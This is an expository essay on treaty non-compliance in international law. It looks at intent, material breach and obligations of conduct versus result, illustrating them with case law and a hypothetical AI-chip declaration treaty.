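# Intent, Materiality and Technical versus Material Breach in Treaty Non-compliance

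## What a treaty breach is and what follows from it

A state breaches a treaty when its conduct does not conform to an obligation under that treaty. The conduct can be an act, such as building a banned weapon, or an omission, such as failing to submit a report. Many treaties on weapons, nuclear material and pollution oblige each party to declare what it holds or emits. A declaration can be wrong because, for example, a clerk miscounted, two ministries read a definition differently, a company hid stock from its own government, or the government lied.

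A hypothetical treaty requires each party to declare the AI chips on its territory. One state declares 1,000,000 chips, but the other parties count 1,030,000 using sales records and site visits. The state says it made an honest mistake.

The gap raises four questions: whether the state breached an obligation, whether it matters if the error was deliberate, whether the state can plead an excuse, and whether the breach is grave enough for the other parties to suspend or end the treaty. A claim of honest mistake bears mainly on the second. If the treaty requires an accurate figure, an inaccurate one does not comply, whatever the clerk believed. Good faith is not among the excuses listed in general international law. As for gravity, an honest miscount can leave inspectors as badly informed as a lie would, although the other parties will usually fear a lie more because of what may be behind it.

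### Two bodies of law

The law of treaties determines whether a treaty is in force for a state, what its terms mean, and when a party may suspend it or leave. The main text is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980. Under Article 42, a party can end, leave or suspend a treaty only on grounds in the treaty or the Convention. A party therefore has no general right to leave or suspend a treaty because another party has breached it. Article 60 does allow a material breach as a ground, and defines it as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose.

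Article 48 of the Convention, headed "Error", concerns a state that joined a treaty on a mistaken assumption about an essential fact. It does not help a state that understood the facts when it joined and later miscounted its chips.

The law of state responsibility determines whether a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. No general treaty covers this field. The standard text is the set of 59 articles in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law. Its guide to the project lists reports by five successive rapporteurs, the earliest from 1956. The UN General Assembly "took note" of the articles in December 2001, according to an editor's note to an extract from the Commission's *Responsibility of States for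 Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

Taking note does not make a text binding law. Courts still rely on the Commission's work, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) cited one of the draft articles years before the set was complete. Some caution is needed, however, because the Commission described its task as "codification and progressive development", and a few articles go beyond what states had already accepted.

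The law of treaties and the law of state responsibility apply side by side. The clearest statement of this comes from the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France, which arose after French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour. The tribunal used the law of treaties to decide whether the agreements between the two states were still in force, and the law of state responsibility to decide the consequences of any breach while they were in force. The ICJ made the same distinction in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, about a 1977 treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube. Hungary had stopped work and pleaded necessity. The Court said that even a successful plea would excuse Hungary from responsibility but would not end the treaty.

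The state with the 30,000 extra chips may therefore have to correct its breach, and perhaps do more, while the treaty remains fully in force. If the other parties lawfully suspended the treaty, the state would still be responsible for its earlier breach.

### The two elements of a wrongful act

Under Article 2 of the 2001 Articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations.

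Attribution is the legal step of treating the conduct of a person or body as the state's own. It is necessary because, as the International Law Commission observed, a state can act only through human beings. Attribution is easy when a ministry official compiles the chip figure. International law treats the state as a unit, so a government cannot deflect the claim by blaming one department. Attribution is harder when a company gives the ministry false numbers.

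To find a breach, one compares what the state did with what the obligation required. Several points in the Commission's commentary bear directly on declarations:

- An act that is only partly contrary to an obligation can still be a breach. A declaration that covers 97 per cent of the chips is not safe for that reason.
- Omissions count as much as acts. The Commission's example is a neutral state that lays mines off its own coast, as a 1907 convention allowed, but fails to give the required notice. Holding chips lawfully and leaving them out of a declaration has the same structure.
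- Damage is not a general requirement. If a treaty obliges states to enact a uniform law, a state that fails to enact it is in breach, and no other party has to show that it lost anything.
- Intent is not a general requirement either, unless the obligation itself contains a mental element.
- Responsibility can arise from "relatively minor infringements" as well as from the gravest wrongs.

All of this depends on the wording of the obligation. If the chip treaty required only a reasonable estimate, or allowed a margin of 5 per cent, a gap of 30,000 might not be a breach. The facts may also be in dispute, for example if the other parties may have counted broken chips or counted some chips twice. The 2001 Articles do not cover rules of evidence, but the Commission noted that in a dispute between two states the claimant must in principle establish responsibility. Once it has done so, a state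 relying on an excuse must prove it, partly because that state is often the only one that knows the facts.

### What declarations do

Inspectors cannot search an entire country, so verification systems commonly require each state to declare what it has and where, and then send inspectors to check. The inspectors learn from the declaration which sites to visit and what they should find there. In later checks, they expect to find the declared opening stock, plus declared arrivals, minus declared removals.

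An error in the opening figure affects every later check against it. Suppose the 30,000 extra chips are in declared buildings and nobody has noticed them. The state could move them to a hidden site, and a full count of the declared buildings would then match the declared 1,000,000 exactly, giving inspectors no reason to look further. Overstatement is also a problem, because a state that declares more chips than it has can secretly buy the difference and still match its declaration.

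A wrong declaration can therefore breach the duty to declare accurately, and it can also hide a breach of another duty, such as a cap on chips or a ban on certain training runs. Parties that discover a gap usually cannot tell at first whether it hides a second breach, because the declared number is the same whether the undeclared chips are boxed in a warehouse or running in an undeclared data centre. The two breaches are legally separate, so proof that the declaration was wrong does not prove that the state exceeded the cap, which the other parties would have to establish with separate evidence. In practice, they will want to see the chips, and probably records of how they have been used, before accepting any explanation.

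### What the state owes and what others may do

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) presents the articles on legal consequences without commentary. The account below draws on those articles and Article 60 of the Vienna Convention.

| Consequence | For which breaches | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep performing, to stop, and to offer assurances against repetition (2001 Articles, 29–30) | Any breach | The duty to stop applies if the breach is continuing; assurances only if circumstances require them |
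| Duty to repair the injury (2001 Articles, 31 and 34–37) | Any breach that causes injury, material or moral | Restitution, compensation and satisfaction, alone or together |
| Countermeasures (2001 Articles, 49–54) | Any breach, but the articles give the right only to an injured state | Prior demand, notice and offer to negotiate; proportionality; reversibility as far as possible; no use of force |
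| Suspension or termination of the treaty (Vienna Convention, 60) | Material breach only | Written notice to the other parties, then normally a wait of at least three months |

States can agree on different rules. Under Article 55, the 2001 Articles give way to special rules, and Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention preserves any provisions a treaty has on breach. A chip treaty with its own compliance procedure could replace much of what the table sets out.

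**Stopping and repairing.** Whether a wrong declaration is a continuing breach depends on the duty. If the duty is to file an accurate figure by a fixed date, the state seems to breach it once, on that date, even if the effects last. If the duty is to keep a declaration accurate, the breach continues until the state corrects the figure. The state still has to supply the right figure in both cases, because under Article 29 the original obligation survives the breach.

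Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the wrong. Here it would probably mean a corrected declaration and access to the places inspectors would have visited had the figure been right. Compensation covers damage that can be assessed in money, perhaps the cost of extra inspections. Satisfaction can be as little as an acknowledgement of the breach or an expression of regret, and it must not humiliate the state. For a small error, the state might well owe only a corrected number, an acknowledgement and an assurance that the ministry has changed how it counts.

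When a state breaches a treaty with one other state, that other state is injured and can claim in its own right. If the treaty has many parties and the duty is owed to the whole group, Article 42 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility treats a particular state as injured only if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach radically changes the position of all the other states with respect to further performance. The Commission gave disarmament treaties as an example of the second possibility, since each party disarms on condition that the rest do. It wanted this possibility read narrowly, and noted that not every breach of such a treaty undermines performance by everyone else.

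A 3 per cent gap could thus be a breach that injures no state in the technical sense of Article 42. The other parties could still demand under Article 48 that the breaching state stop and give assurances, because the duty protects a collective interest. Article 54 leaves open whether they could also take countermeasures, and the Commission called the practice "embryonic".

**Countermeasures.** A countermeasure is a temporary refusal to perform a duty owed to the state in breach, meant to bring that state back into compliance. For instance, an injured party might withhold data on its own data centres, which would otherwise be a breach, until the declaring state corrects its figure. Countermeasures differ from retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts, such as ending voluntary aid, that a state may take without proving a breach.

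The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of what it intends to do, and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its response must be commensurate with the injury, but tribunals do not judge this by arithmetic alone. In the *Air Service Agreement* arbitration, France had refused to let an American airline switch aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal let the suspension stand, although it did more harm than France's refusal had, because the tribunal also weighed the principle at stake. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, by contrast, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia's response to Hungary's breach was disproportionate because it diverted the Danube and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

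Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. The Commission remarked that notice of an activity has no value once the activity has taken place, so a party that withholds a notification as a countermeasure may be unable to undo the effect by providing it later. In a verification treaty, withholding data also leaves all parties knowing less, which makes it a poor response to a lack of information.

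A state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment of a disputed count also risks being wrong. If the true number was 1,000,000 after all, the party that withheld its data in response is the one in breach.

An honest mistake is a poor defence, but it has practical value here. Countermeasures may be used to induce compliance but not to punish, and they must end once the responsible state has met its obligations. A government that corrects its figure quickly, opens the sites and makes good any damage removes the grounds for them.

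**Suspending or ending the treaty.** Whether a party may suspend or end the treaty depends on the gravity of the breach. The Commission explained that any breach, however slight, gives rise to responsibility, but gravity matters under Article 60 because that rule concerns the survival of the treaty itself. A party can also lose this remedy through delay. Under Article 45 of the United Nations convention, a party that knows the facts but continues to treat the treaty as valid and in operation may lose the right to invoke the breach. Even where the remedy is available, it may be unattractive, since a party that suspends a verification treaty will generally lose the treaty's inspections as well.

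### The term "technical breach"

People sometimes call a small or procedural discrepancy a "technical breach", but the phrase has no fixed legal meaning and appears in neither the Vienna Convention nor the 2001 Articles. The Convention has a separate category for material breaches. The 2001 Articles, in the Centre for International Law text, have one for "serious" breaches, but it covers only breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart. A state that commits a breach in neither category must still stop it and repair the harm.

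A government that calls its error technical may mean that it did not really break the treaty, which is wrong if the duty was to declare accurately. It may instead mean that the breach is not material. That could well be right, but showing it requires an argument about the provision and its purpose. A small number is not enough to show it. Nor is the fact that the rule concerns paperwork, because inspectors in a verification system start from the paperwork. Calling the error technical also tends to imply that it did no harm. With 30,000 chips unaccounted for, the other parties cannot know whether that is true until someone finds them.

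## Whether a breach requires intent or negligence

Lack of intent is no defence to a breach unless the obligation itself contains a mental element. Without one, as the International Law Commission (2007) says of Article 2 of the 2001 Articles, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". Lawyers call this objective responsibility. A government whose chip count proves 30,000 too low will probably say that nobody meant to mislead, but under this rule that does not excuse the breach.

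Whether a breach requires intent or negligence depends on the obligation, since the International Law Commission declined to presume any one standard. Some obligations depend on what officials knew or intended, while others set a standard of care, so that negligence decides whether the state is in breach. Suppose a treaty provides that each party "shall declare the number of AI chips on its territory". A miscount breaches this clause even if officials acted honestly and carefully. If the treaty instead bans "knowingly submitting a false declaration", the other parties must prove that someone knew the declaration was false. If it requires only reasonable efforts to count, a miscount is a breach only if the ministry was careless. Lawyers call this standard due diligence.

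### Primary and secondary rules

The Commission could leave the question of fault to each obligation because it had separated primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must do, such as file a declaration or warn ships about mines. Secondary rules determine when a state is responsible for failing to do it, and what it then owes. Roberto Ago, the Commission's second rapporteur on the subject, insisted on this separation from the 1960s onwards, and the 2001 Articles consist almost entirely of secondary rules.

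Earlier attempts had mixed the two. At a League of Nations conference in The Hague in 1930, delegates from 42 states spent four weeks on responsibility for injuries to foreigners and adopted only ten articles before giving up (Paddeu and Tams 2022, *Encoding the law of State responsibility with courage and resolve*). The Commission's first rapporteur, Francisco García-Amador, then took up the same subject. His 1961 draft combined general rules on attribution and reparation with rules on the rights of foreigners, expulsion, mob violence and public debts.

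A draft of that kind invites an argument about fault that can't be resolved, because no single answer fits every duty. A duty to protect foreigners from a mob is most naturally a duty of care, since no police force can stop every riot. A duty to enact a particular law is different, because the parliament either enacts it or does not. The Commission no longer needed a single answer once it had moved the question into the primary rules.

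Some critics thought this changed only the form. Crawford, who was defending his own text as the Commission's last rapporteur on the subject, reports the complaint that fault had been removed from the Articles but came back "interstitially", through gaps in the text. He replied that different obligations set different standards, from due diligence to strict liability, and that a general text should neither require fault nor exclude it. He also conceded that nobody could eliminate the significance of fault altogether.

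The critics have a point where a treaty is badly drafted. If a declaration clause is vague about how accurate the figure must be, the parties will end up arguing about fault as a question of interpretation. The secondary rules also contain a few mental elements. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's text, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of the act. A chip-exporting country that supplied wrong shipping records, which the importing country then used in a false declaration, would not be responsible under Article 16 if it did not know what was happening.

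### The older dispute over fault

Many earlier writers assumed that a state had to be at fault to commit an international wrong. Lassa Oppenheim, whose treatise was a standard work in English, wrote that such a wrong presumes that the state acted "wilfully and maliciously" or, in the case of an omission, "with culpable negligence".

The main challenge to requiring fault came from Dionisio Anzilotti, an Italian jurist who later presided over the Permanent Court of International Justice. In a passage quoted in Pellet's *The Definition of Responsibility in International Law*, Anzilotti wrote that violating an obligation is enough to create a new legal relationship, in which one state must make reparation and the other can demand it. His account does not require guilt. One argument for leaving fault out is that it is a quality of people, and a state's officials may hold quite different beliefs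 about the same figure. Pellet's more practical reason is that diplomatic usage and the coexistence of equal sovereigns could not accommodate a requirement of fault.

The *Caire* award of 1929 is the usual authority for Anzilotti's side. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a French national living in Mexico, and when they failed they took him to a barracks and shot him. Jan Verzijl, the presiding commissioner of the French-Mexican Claims Commission, held Mexico responsible. He relied expressly on "objective responsibility", under which a state is responsible for its officials' acts even if it is not itself at fault. The officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means their position gave them.

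*Caire* is weaker support for strict liability than it first appears, because the killing was deliberate and Verzijl did not have to decide what happens when everyone involved acts in good faith. He rejected the argument that a state escapes responsibility when its officers exceed their powers. A ministry therefore cannot disown an official who falsifies the count in a declaration, but *Caire* does not settle whether a clerk's honest miscount is a breach.

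The best-known case on the fault theory, *Corfu Channel*, came twenty years later. According to the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, the British destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage* struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946. The United Kingdom put the losses at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the channel. The United Kingdom argued that Albania had laid the mines or connived in laying them or, alternatively, that it had known about them and failed to warn shipping.

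The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), a summary of the ruling. The Court did not accept that Albania had laid the mines or connived in it, but accepted the alternative case that Albania knew of the minelaying. There was no direct evidence of this. The Court said that a state's control over its waters does not by itself prove that the state knows what happens there, or shift the burden of proof. But because control also keeps evidence out of the claimant's reach, the claimant may rely more freely on inference, provided that the inference leaves no room for reasonable doubt. The Court inferred Albania's knowledge from its behaviour before and after the explosions, and from experts' opinion that lookouts on the coast would have noticed the minelaying.

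Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, rejected both the inference and the theory of risk he saw behind it. He pointed out that the experts had assumed normal weather and suitably placed lookout posts, and had known when to expect the test boat. Citing Oppenheim, he insisted that responsibility requires at least *culpa*, which covers negligence as well as intent. He could not find such negligence in the coastal watch of a small country with limited resources. He argued that holding Albania responsible merely because the mines were in its waters would import a theory that belonged to the domestic law of some states.

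Writers on both sides have cited the majority judgment in support. Albania's knowledge probably mattered because the duty was to warn ships about the mines, which a state cannot do if it does not know about them. On that reading, the case supports neither a general requirement of fault nor a general rule of strict liability. For declarations, the case is more useful on the question of proof. If a treaty did make knowledge part of the breach, the other parties could ask a tribunal to infer it, without a confession, from purchase orders, customs records or electricity bills that the government must have seen.

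The fault theory has since lost most of its supporters. According to Paddeu and Tams, one of the field's basic presumptions today is that responsibility does not necessarily depend on fault or damage. They also found that the International Court of Justice had cited the 2001 Articles in 13 of the 38 decisions since 2001 that raised questions of responsibility, and that it followed the Articles' structure even where it did not cite them.

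### Officials who did not pass on information

No court has ruled on an honest miscount in an arms declaration. The closest cases concern police officers who failed to tell arrested foreigners that they could have their consulate notified. Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963) requires the authorities to give this information without delay.

Arizona police arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, in 1982 after a killing during an attempted bank robbery. The authorities did not tell them that they had a right to have the German consulate notified. A court sentenced them to death, and the consulate learned of the case only in 1992, from the brothers. Arizona executed both men in early 1999. In its 2001 *LaGrand* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had breached its obligations to Germany and to the brothers. Germany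 did not have to show that anyone in Arizona had meant to keep the consulate away, that consular help would have changed the verdict, or that the brothers would have asked for it.

*LaGrand* is limited as authority on fault because the United States admitted that it had failed to give the information. Crawford notes that parties rarely agree on the breach and argue only about the consequences. The *Avena* judgment of 2004 is stronger authority because more was in dispute. Mexico brought the cases of 52 of its nationals on death row in the United States, and the Court found that the authorities had failed to inform 51 of them as Article 36 required. It held that the duty arises once the officers realise that the person is a foreigner, or have grounds to think that he probably is. The officers' awareness therefore mattered only in determining when the duty began, and after that a failure to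 inform was a breach whether they forgot or refused.

Local officials were responsible for most of these failures, but that did not excuse the United States either. When Germany asked the Court to stop Walter LaGrand's execution, the Court said in its order, which the International Law Commission quotes, that the Governor of Arizona also had to respect the international undertakings of the United States. A federal government would likewise be responsible if one of its provinces miscounted its chips.

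The remedies were modest. Both brothers were dead by 2001, and Germany had not asked for compensation, but it did want assurances that the failure would not recur. The Court found that a large American programme of training and guidance for police met that request. It added that an apology would not be enough if German nationals again received severe sentences without having been given the required information. In such cases the United States would have to review and reconsider the conviction and sentence, by means it chose. In *Avena* the Court ordered the same review for the Mexican nationals but refused Mexico's request to annul the convictions.

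The parallel with a chip declaration is imperfect, since a prisoner facing execution has a stronger claim to a remedy than a treaty partner given a wrong figure. But both duties require an official to pass on information by a certain time, and failing to do so is a breach whatever the official's reasons.

### An obligation with intent built in

Genocide is the standard example of a breach that does require intent. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines it as certain acts, such as killing, committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The same acts committed without that intent are not genocide, though they may be other grave crimes.

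In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice applied that definition to a state. It found overwhelming evidence of mass killings across Bosnia during the war of 1992–1995, but held that Bosnia had not proved the specific intent for most of them. Bosnia argued that the overall pattern of atrocities revealed the intent. The Court answered that a pattern would prove intent only if it could point to nothing else. The Court found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces committed it in July 1995. It did not attribute their acts to Serbia, but held that Serbia had breached its separate duties to prevent and punish genocide.

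The Court also raised the standard of proof. It required "fully conclusive" evidence both for charges of exceptional gravity against a state and for attribution. For the claims about prevention and punishment, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

If a treaty prohibited only deliberately false declarations, which may seem fairer, the other parties would have to prove what foreign officials were thinking. Because deliberate deceit is a grave accusation, a tribunal might well demand stronger evidence for it than for a miscount. A state with bad records could then become almost impossible to hold to account. A treaty can avoid this problem by including both an ordinary duty to declare accurately and an aggravated duty not to deceive.

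### Where intent matters after a breach

Intent regains much of its importance once the breach is established.

The amount of compensation depends mainly on the damage, so an error and a lie that cause the same extra inspections should lead to about the same compensation. Intent can still affect how far the state's liability extends. The commentary to Article 31 lists whether state organs caused the harm deliberately among the factors that may connect a breach to a remote loss. Satisfaction is more flexible, so if officials falsified the figures, the other parties could reasonably ask for more than an acknowledgement, such as an inquiry and disciplinary action against those officials.

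The appropriate assurances of non-repetition depend on why the breach happened. In *Avena*, Mexico asked for guarantees because it alleged a "regular and continuing" pattern of breaches. The Court found no proof of a general pattern and considered the existing American programme sufficient. A ministry that misread a definition can offer a new counting procedure. If a ministry lied, a new procedure would do little to reassure the other parties, who will want access that lets them check its claims themselves.

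Intent can also affect countermeasures. Article 51 requires an injured state to consider the gravity of the wrongful act when judging what response is proportionate, and a deliberate falsehood is easier to present as grave.

Article 40 comes closest to grading breaches by their character. It applies to a "gross or systematic" failure to fulfil an obligation under a peremptory norm. According to the Commission's commentary, a systematic violation is organised and deliberate, while "gross" refers to the intensity of the violation or its effects. Intent to violate the norm is one factor that may show a breach is serious. Other states must cooperate to end such a breach and must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful. A duty to declare chips is clearly not a peremptory norm, so even systematic lying about chips would fall outside Article 40.

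An earlier draft had gone further and used the term "international crimes" of states. Crawford argued that a real criminal regime would need precise definitions, an investigation procedure, a fair trial, sanctions, and a way for the state to clear its name. The draft had none of these, and punitive damages had been deliberately left out. The Commission replaced the idea of state crimes with what became Article 40.

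### The objection about clerical errors

State responsibility is mostly about restoring what the breach disturbed, whereas criminal law requires a guilty mind because it punishes. If the consequence of an error is that the state must correct it, the absence of guilt is a poor reason to leave it uncorrected. Strict responsibility can still look unjust because it puts a clerk's mistake and a government's lie in the same category, which domestic criminal law would not do. In *Corfu Channel*, both parties had called the mining a crime, but *Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer* (1949) observed that the Court was not a criminal court and had to decide on responsibility without using that label.

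The usual reply to the objection is therefore that the law can grade the consequences and leave the finding of breach alone. This is largely persuasive. A fault requirement would also create a bad incentive, since the less a ministry checked its figures, the more honestly it could plead ignorance. (Whether ignorance can ever excuse a breach is a separate question, which belongs to the law on force majeure.)

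The reply's one real weakness is that courts graded the breaches in *LaGrand* and *Avena*, but most treaty disputes never reach a court. The other parties then decide for themselves whether an error was innocent, and their existing view of the government concerned may influence them. A friendly state with a sloppy ministry may get a quiet request for new figures, while a rival that made the same mistake faces public accusations and perhaps sanctions. A state that expects to be distrusted therefore has good reason to keep the working papers behind its declaration, even though it does not legally need them to show good faith.

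## Reporting duties of effort and reporting duties of result

If a treaty does not mention intent, whether an honest mistake is a breach depends mostly on whether the treaty requires an outcome (an obligation of result) or an effort (an obligation of conduct). Under an obligation of result, such as "declare all facilities", omitting a single facility is a breach. Under an obligation of conduct, such as "take appropriate measures to ensure accurate reporting", the same omission is a breach only if the measures were inadequate.

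Whether a reporting duty is an obligation of result or of conduct settles most arguments about honest error, because it determines which evidence matters. To prove the breach of an obligation of result, the other parties need only show that a facility exists and that the declaration omits it. If the obligation is one of conduct, they must show how the ministry worked, which records it used and whether it ignored warning signs, and most of that evidence is in the government's own files.

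In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice gave a test for each type. A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal to reach the objective, but not if it uses them and still falls short. It breaches an obligation of result if it does not bring about the result. The Court added that neither type is automatically more onerous. Any government could meet an obligation of result to report the address of its only data centre in an afternoon, whereas an obligation of conduct to make every effort to find smuggled chips could occupy a customs service for years.

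### From French contract law to the 2001 Articles

The distinction comes from French contract law. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, credits it to Demogue, a French scholar of the early twentieth century. A party under an *obligation de résultat* guarantees a specific result, while a party under an *obligation de moyens* owes only due care. For instance, a carrier must deliver the parcel, while a surgeon must treat the patient with due care but does not promise a cure.

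Roberto Ago brought similar terms into the draft on state responsibility. According to the International Law Commission's guide, his sixth report, in 1977, proposed separate articles on duties to adopt a specific course of conduct and duties to achieve a particular result. The Commission's drafting committee adopted texts that year as draft Articles 20 and 21.

Ago, however, had changed the meaning of the terms. French lawyers ask whether the debtor guaranteed the outcome, whereas Ago asked whether the treaty prescribed the state's steps or left it free to choose its own means. The two tests can produce opposite labels. Suppose a treaty requires each party to submit a certain form by 1 March. In Ago's scheme this is an obligation of conduct, because the treaty specifies the act. To a French lawyer it is an obligation of result, because only submitting the form satisfies it. A government that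 read Ago's label in the French sense could wrongly conclude that a reasonable attempt to submit the form was enough. Dupuy (1999) devoted an article, *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*, to the trouble the classification caused.

The draft articles also added little, because the general definition of a breach already covers a state that fails to do what a duty of conduct requires or to achieve what a duty of result requires. The International Law Commission dropped both articles after Crawford reviewed the chapter in 1999. Under Article 12 of the 2001 text, there is a breach whenever an act does not conform to an obligation, "regardless of its origin or character". The Commission said in its commentary that the distinction between conduct and result may help to establish when a breach has occurred, but has no specific consequences under the Articles.

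The Commission illustrated this with *Colozza v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1985. An Italian court had tried a man in his absence and sentenced him to six years in prison. He had received no actual notice of the trial and could not contest the conviction afterwards. The European Court treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but it still examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective, rather than finding a breach from his absence alone.

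Courts have nonetheless kept using the distinction, because they have to interpret particular duties and it helps them do so.

### Notification and prevention in Pulp Mills

In the *Pulp Mills* case, a court applied both kinds of duty to the same project. The Uruguay River forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay, and a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, governs its use. In 2005, Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on its bank of the river, over strenuous Argentine objections (Payne, 2010). Argentina complained that Uruguay had both bypassed the treaty's notification and consultation procedure and breached its duties to protect the river environment.

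Argentina won on procedure. Under the Statute, Uruguay had to inform a joint river commission (CARU) of its plans. The International Court of Justice's page on the case, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, records that Uruguay had not done so. According to Payne, Uruguay also had to notify and consult Argentina before authorising the mills and letting construction start. Such a duty works as an obligation of result, since the state either gives notice in time or does not.

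In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent pollution as a duty of effort rather than result. It required Uruguay to "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to its neighbour's environment. This standard of due diligence involves adopting suitable rules, enforcing them vigilantly and assessing the environmental impact of a risky project beforehand. The press release issued with the judgment states that Uruguay breached its procedural obligations but did not breach its substantive ones by authorising the mill that was built.

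The Court said that the procedural and substantive duties were linked but that a state must answer for each separately. Argentina therefore did not have to prove pollution to win on notification. The case is weaker authority on inaccurate reports because Uruguay skipped a required step. The Court did not have to decide what happens when a state gives notice on time but includes a wrong figure.

### How the 2025 climate opinion classifies reporting duties

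Climate treaties contain many reporting duties, and states disagreed before the International Court of Justice about whether those in the Paris Agreement were duties of effort or of result. The Court called the distinction useful but not clear-cut, and said that one must examine each provision on its own terms.

Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement shows how the choice of verb affects the type of duty. Under its first sentence, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive nationally determined contributions, the climate plans that parties set for themselves. The Court classified this as an obligation of result. Under the second sentence, parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving" what those plans contain, which the Court classified as an obligation of conduct. The word "shall" makes both duties binding but does not determine their type.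 A party has either communicated a plan or not, whereas "pursue" and "with the aim of" describe an effort.

The table shows how the Court classified the main reporting duties, with some related duties for comparison. UNFCCC is the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.

| Duty | Provision | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Develop, update and publish national inventories of emissions and removals | UNFCCC, 4(1)(a) | Result |
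| Formulate and publish national programmes | UNFCCC, 4(1)(b) | Result |
| Communicate information on implementation | UNFCCC, 4(1)(j) | Result |
| Communicate a national climate plan every five years, register it and account for it | Paris Agreement, 4(9), 4(12) and 4(13) | Result |
| Set a sufficiently ambitious plan | Paris Agreement, 4(3) | Due diligence, to a stringent standard |
| Pursue domestic measures to carry out the plan | Paris Agreement, 4(2) | Conduct |
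| Co-operate in developing low-emission technologies | UNFCCC, 4(1)(c) | Conduct |
| Submit reports under the transparency rules | Paris Agreement, 13 | Not classified |

The duties to produce and submit documents are obligations of result, but a document's contents can be subject to a standard of effort. A party that communicates no climate plan is in breach regardless of its efforts. If it does communicate one, whether the plan is ambitious enough depends on whether the party did its utmost.

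For a declaration, the equivalent distinction is between filing it and getting it right. The Court said that a state cannot discharge an obligation of result through a mere formality, so an emissions inventory of invented numbers would presumably fail. It did not say that every wrong figure is a breach, and an honest error is harder to classify. Emissions inventories contain many estimates, and the UNFCCC requires parties to use comparable methods. A party that properly applied the agreed method to data that later proved wrong may well have complied. The Paris Agreement's wording on accounting for national plans is also fairly soft, since it requires parties to "promote" accuracy and completeness. Chips are easier to count than emissions, so a plain duty to declare their number leaves less room to argue that a party complied despite reporting a wrong figure.

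### How courts measure due diligence

If a treaty requires only effort, the parties need a way to judge whether a ministry made enough effort. The International Court of Justice described due diligence as what is reasonable in a state's specific circumstances. It also said that the standard should be applied objectively, so officials' sincere belief that their checks were adequate would not be enough. The Court was discussing environmental harm, but applying its criteria to declarations is a fairly close analogy, because several of them concern how a government collects and uses information.

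The Court considered the foreseeability of harm together with its gravity, so a state must do more when the harm is more probable and serious. An error in a chip declaration is foreseeable if, for example, a supplier has misreported before or a data centre draws far more electricity than its declared chips could use. A gap that could hide a large training run is graver than one involving old chips in university laboratories, and so calls for closer checks.

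Errors don't become unforeseeable just because a ministry declined to collect data, since the Court said that states must actively seek the information they need to assess a risk. States also may not disregard plausible signs of risk, a point the Court took from the law of the sea tribunal's 2011 opinion on seabed mining.

The standard also depends on available technology, because the Court expects states to use readily available tools, though their cost matters. If software for matching chip serial numbers with customs entries became cheap, a ministry that still relied on a few telephone calls to suppliers would find it harder to defend its methods. Agreed technical standards can also raise the expected level of care, even if they are not binding. A counting manual adopted by the parties could become the benchmark for a ministry's work without being part of the treaty.

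Finally, the standard varies with a state's capacity. A state with more money and a stronger administration must do more, and its duties grow as its capacity does. Under the Court's approach, each state's circumstances count, not only whether it is a developed or developing country. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be in breach for failing to take preventive measures. But limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption.

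### One chip declaration under three wordings

Suppose a supplier sells servers with eight AI chips in each. A software fault drops 3,750 servers from its sales register, so its report to the ministry is 30,000 chips short. The ministry adds up the reports from all suppliers and declares 1,000,000 chips, when the true number is 1,030,000. Nobody in the company or the government notices.

If the treaty says "Each party shall declare the number of AI chips on its territory," the duty is an obligation of result, and the state has breached it regardless of where the error originated. The inaccurate declaration is the government's own act, so the other parties do not have to attribute the supplier's mistake to the state.

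A clause reading "Each party shall take appropriate measures to ensure that its declaration of AI chips is accurate" creates an obligation of conduct. If a supplier mistakenly leaves servers out of its returns to the ministry, that error does not by itself put the state in breach. The state is in breach if the ministry copied the returns without checking them and the government's customs entries would have revealed the missing servers. It is probably not in breach if the ministry compared the returns with customs entries and inspected a sample of sites. Those checks could still have missed the servers if, for example, the supplier had used the same faulty register for its customs paperwork.

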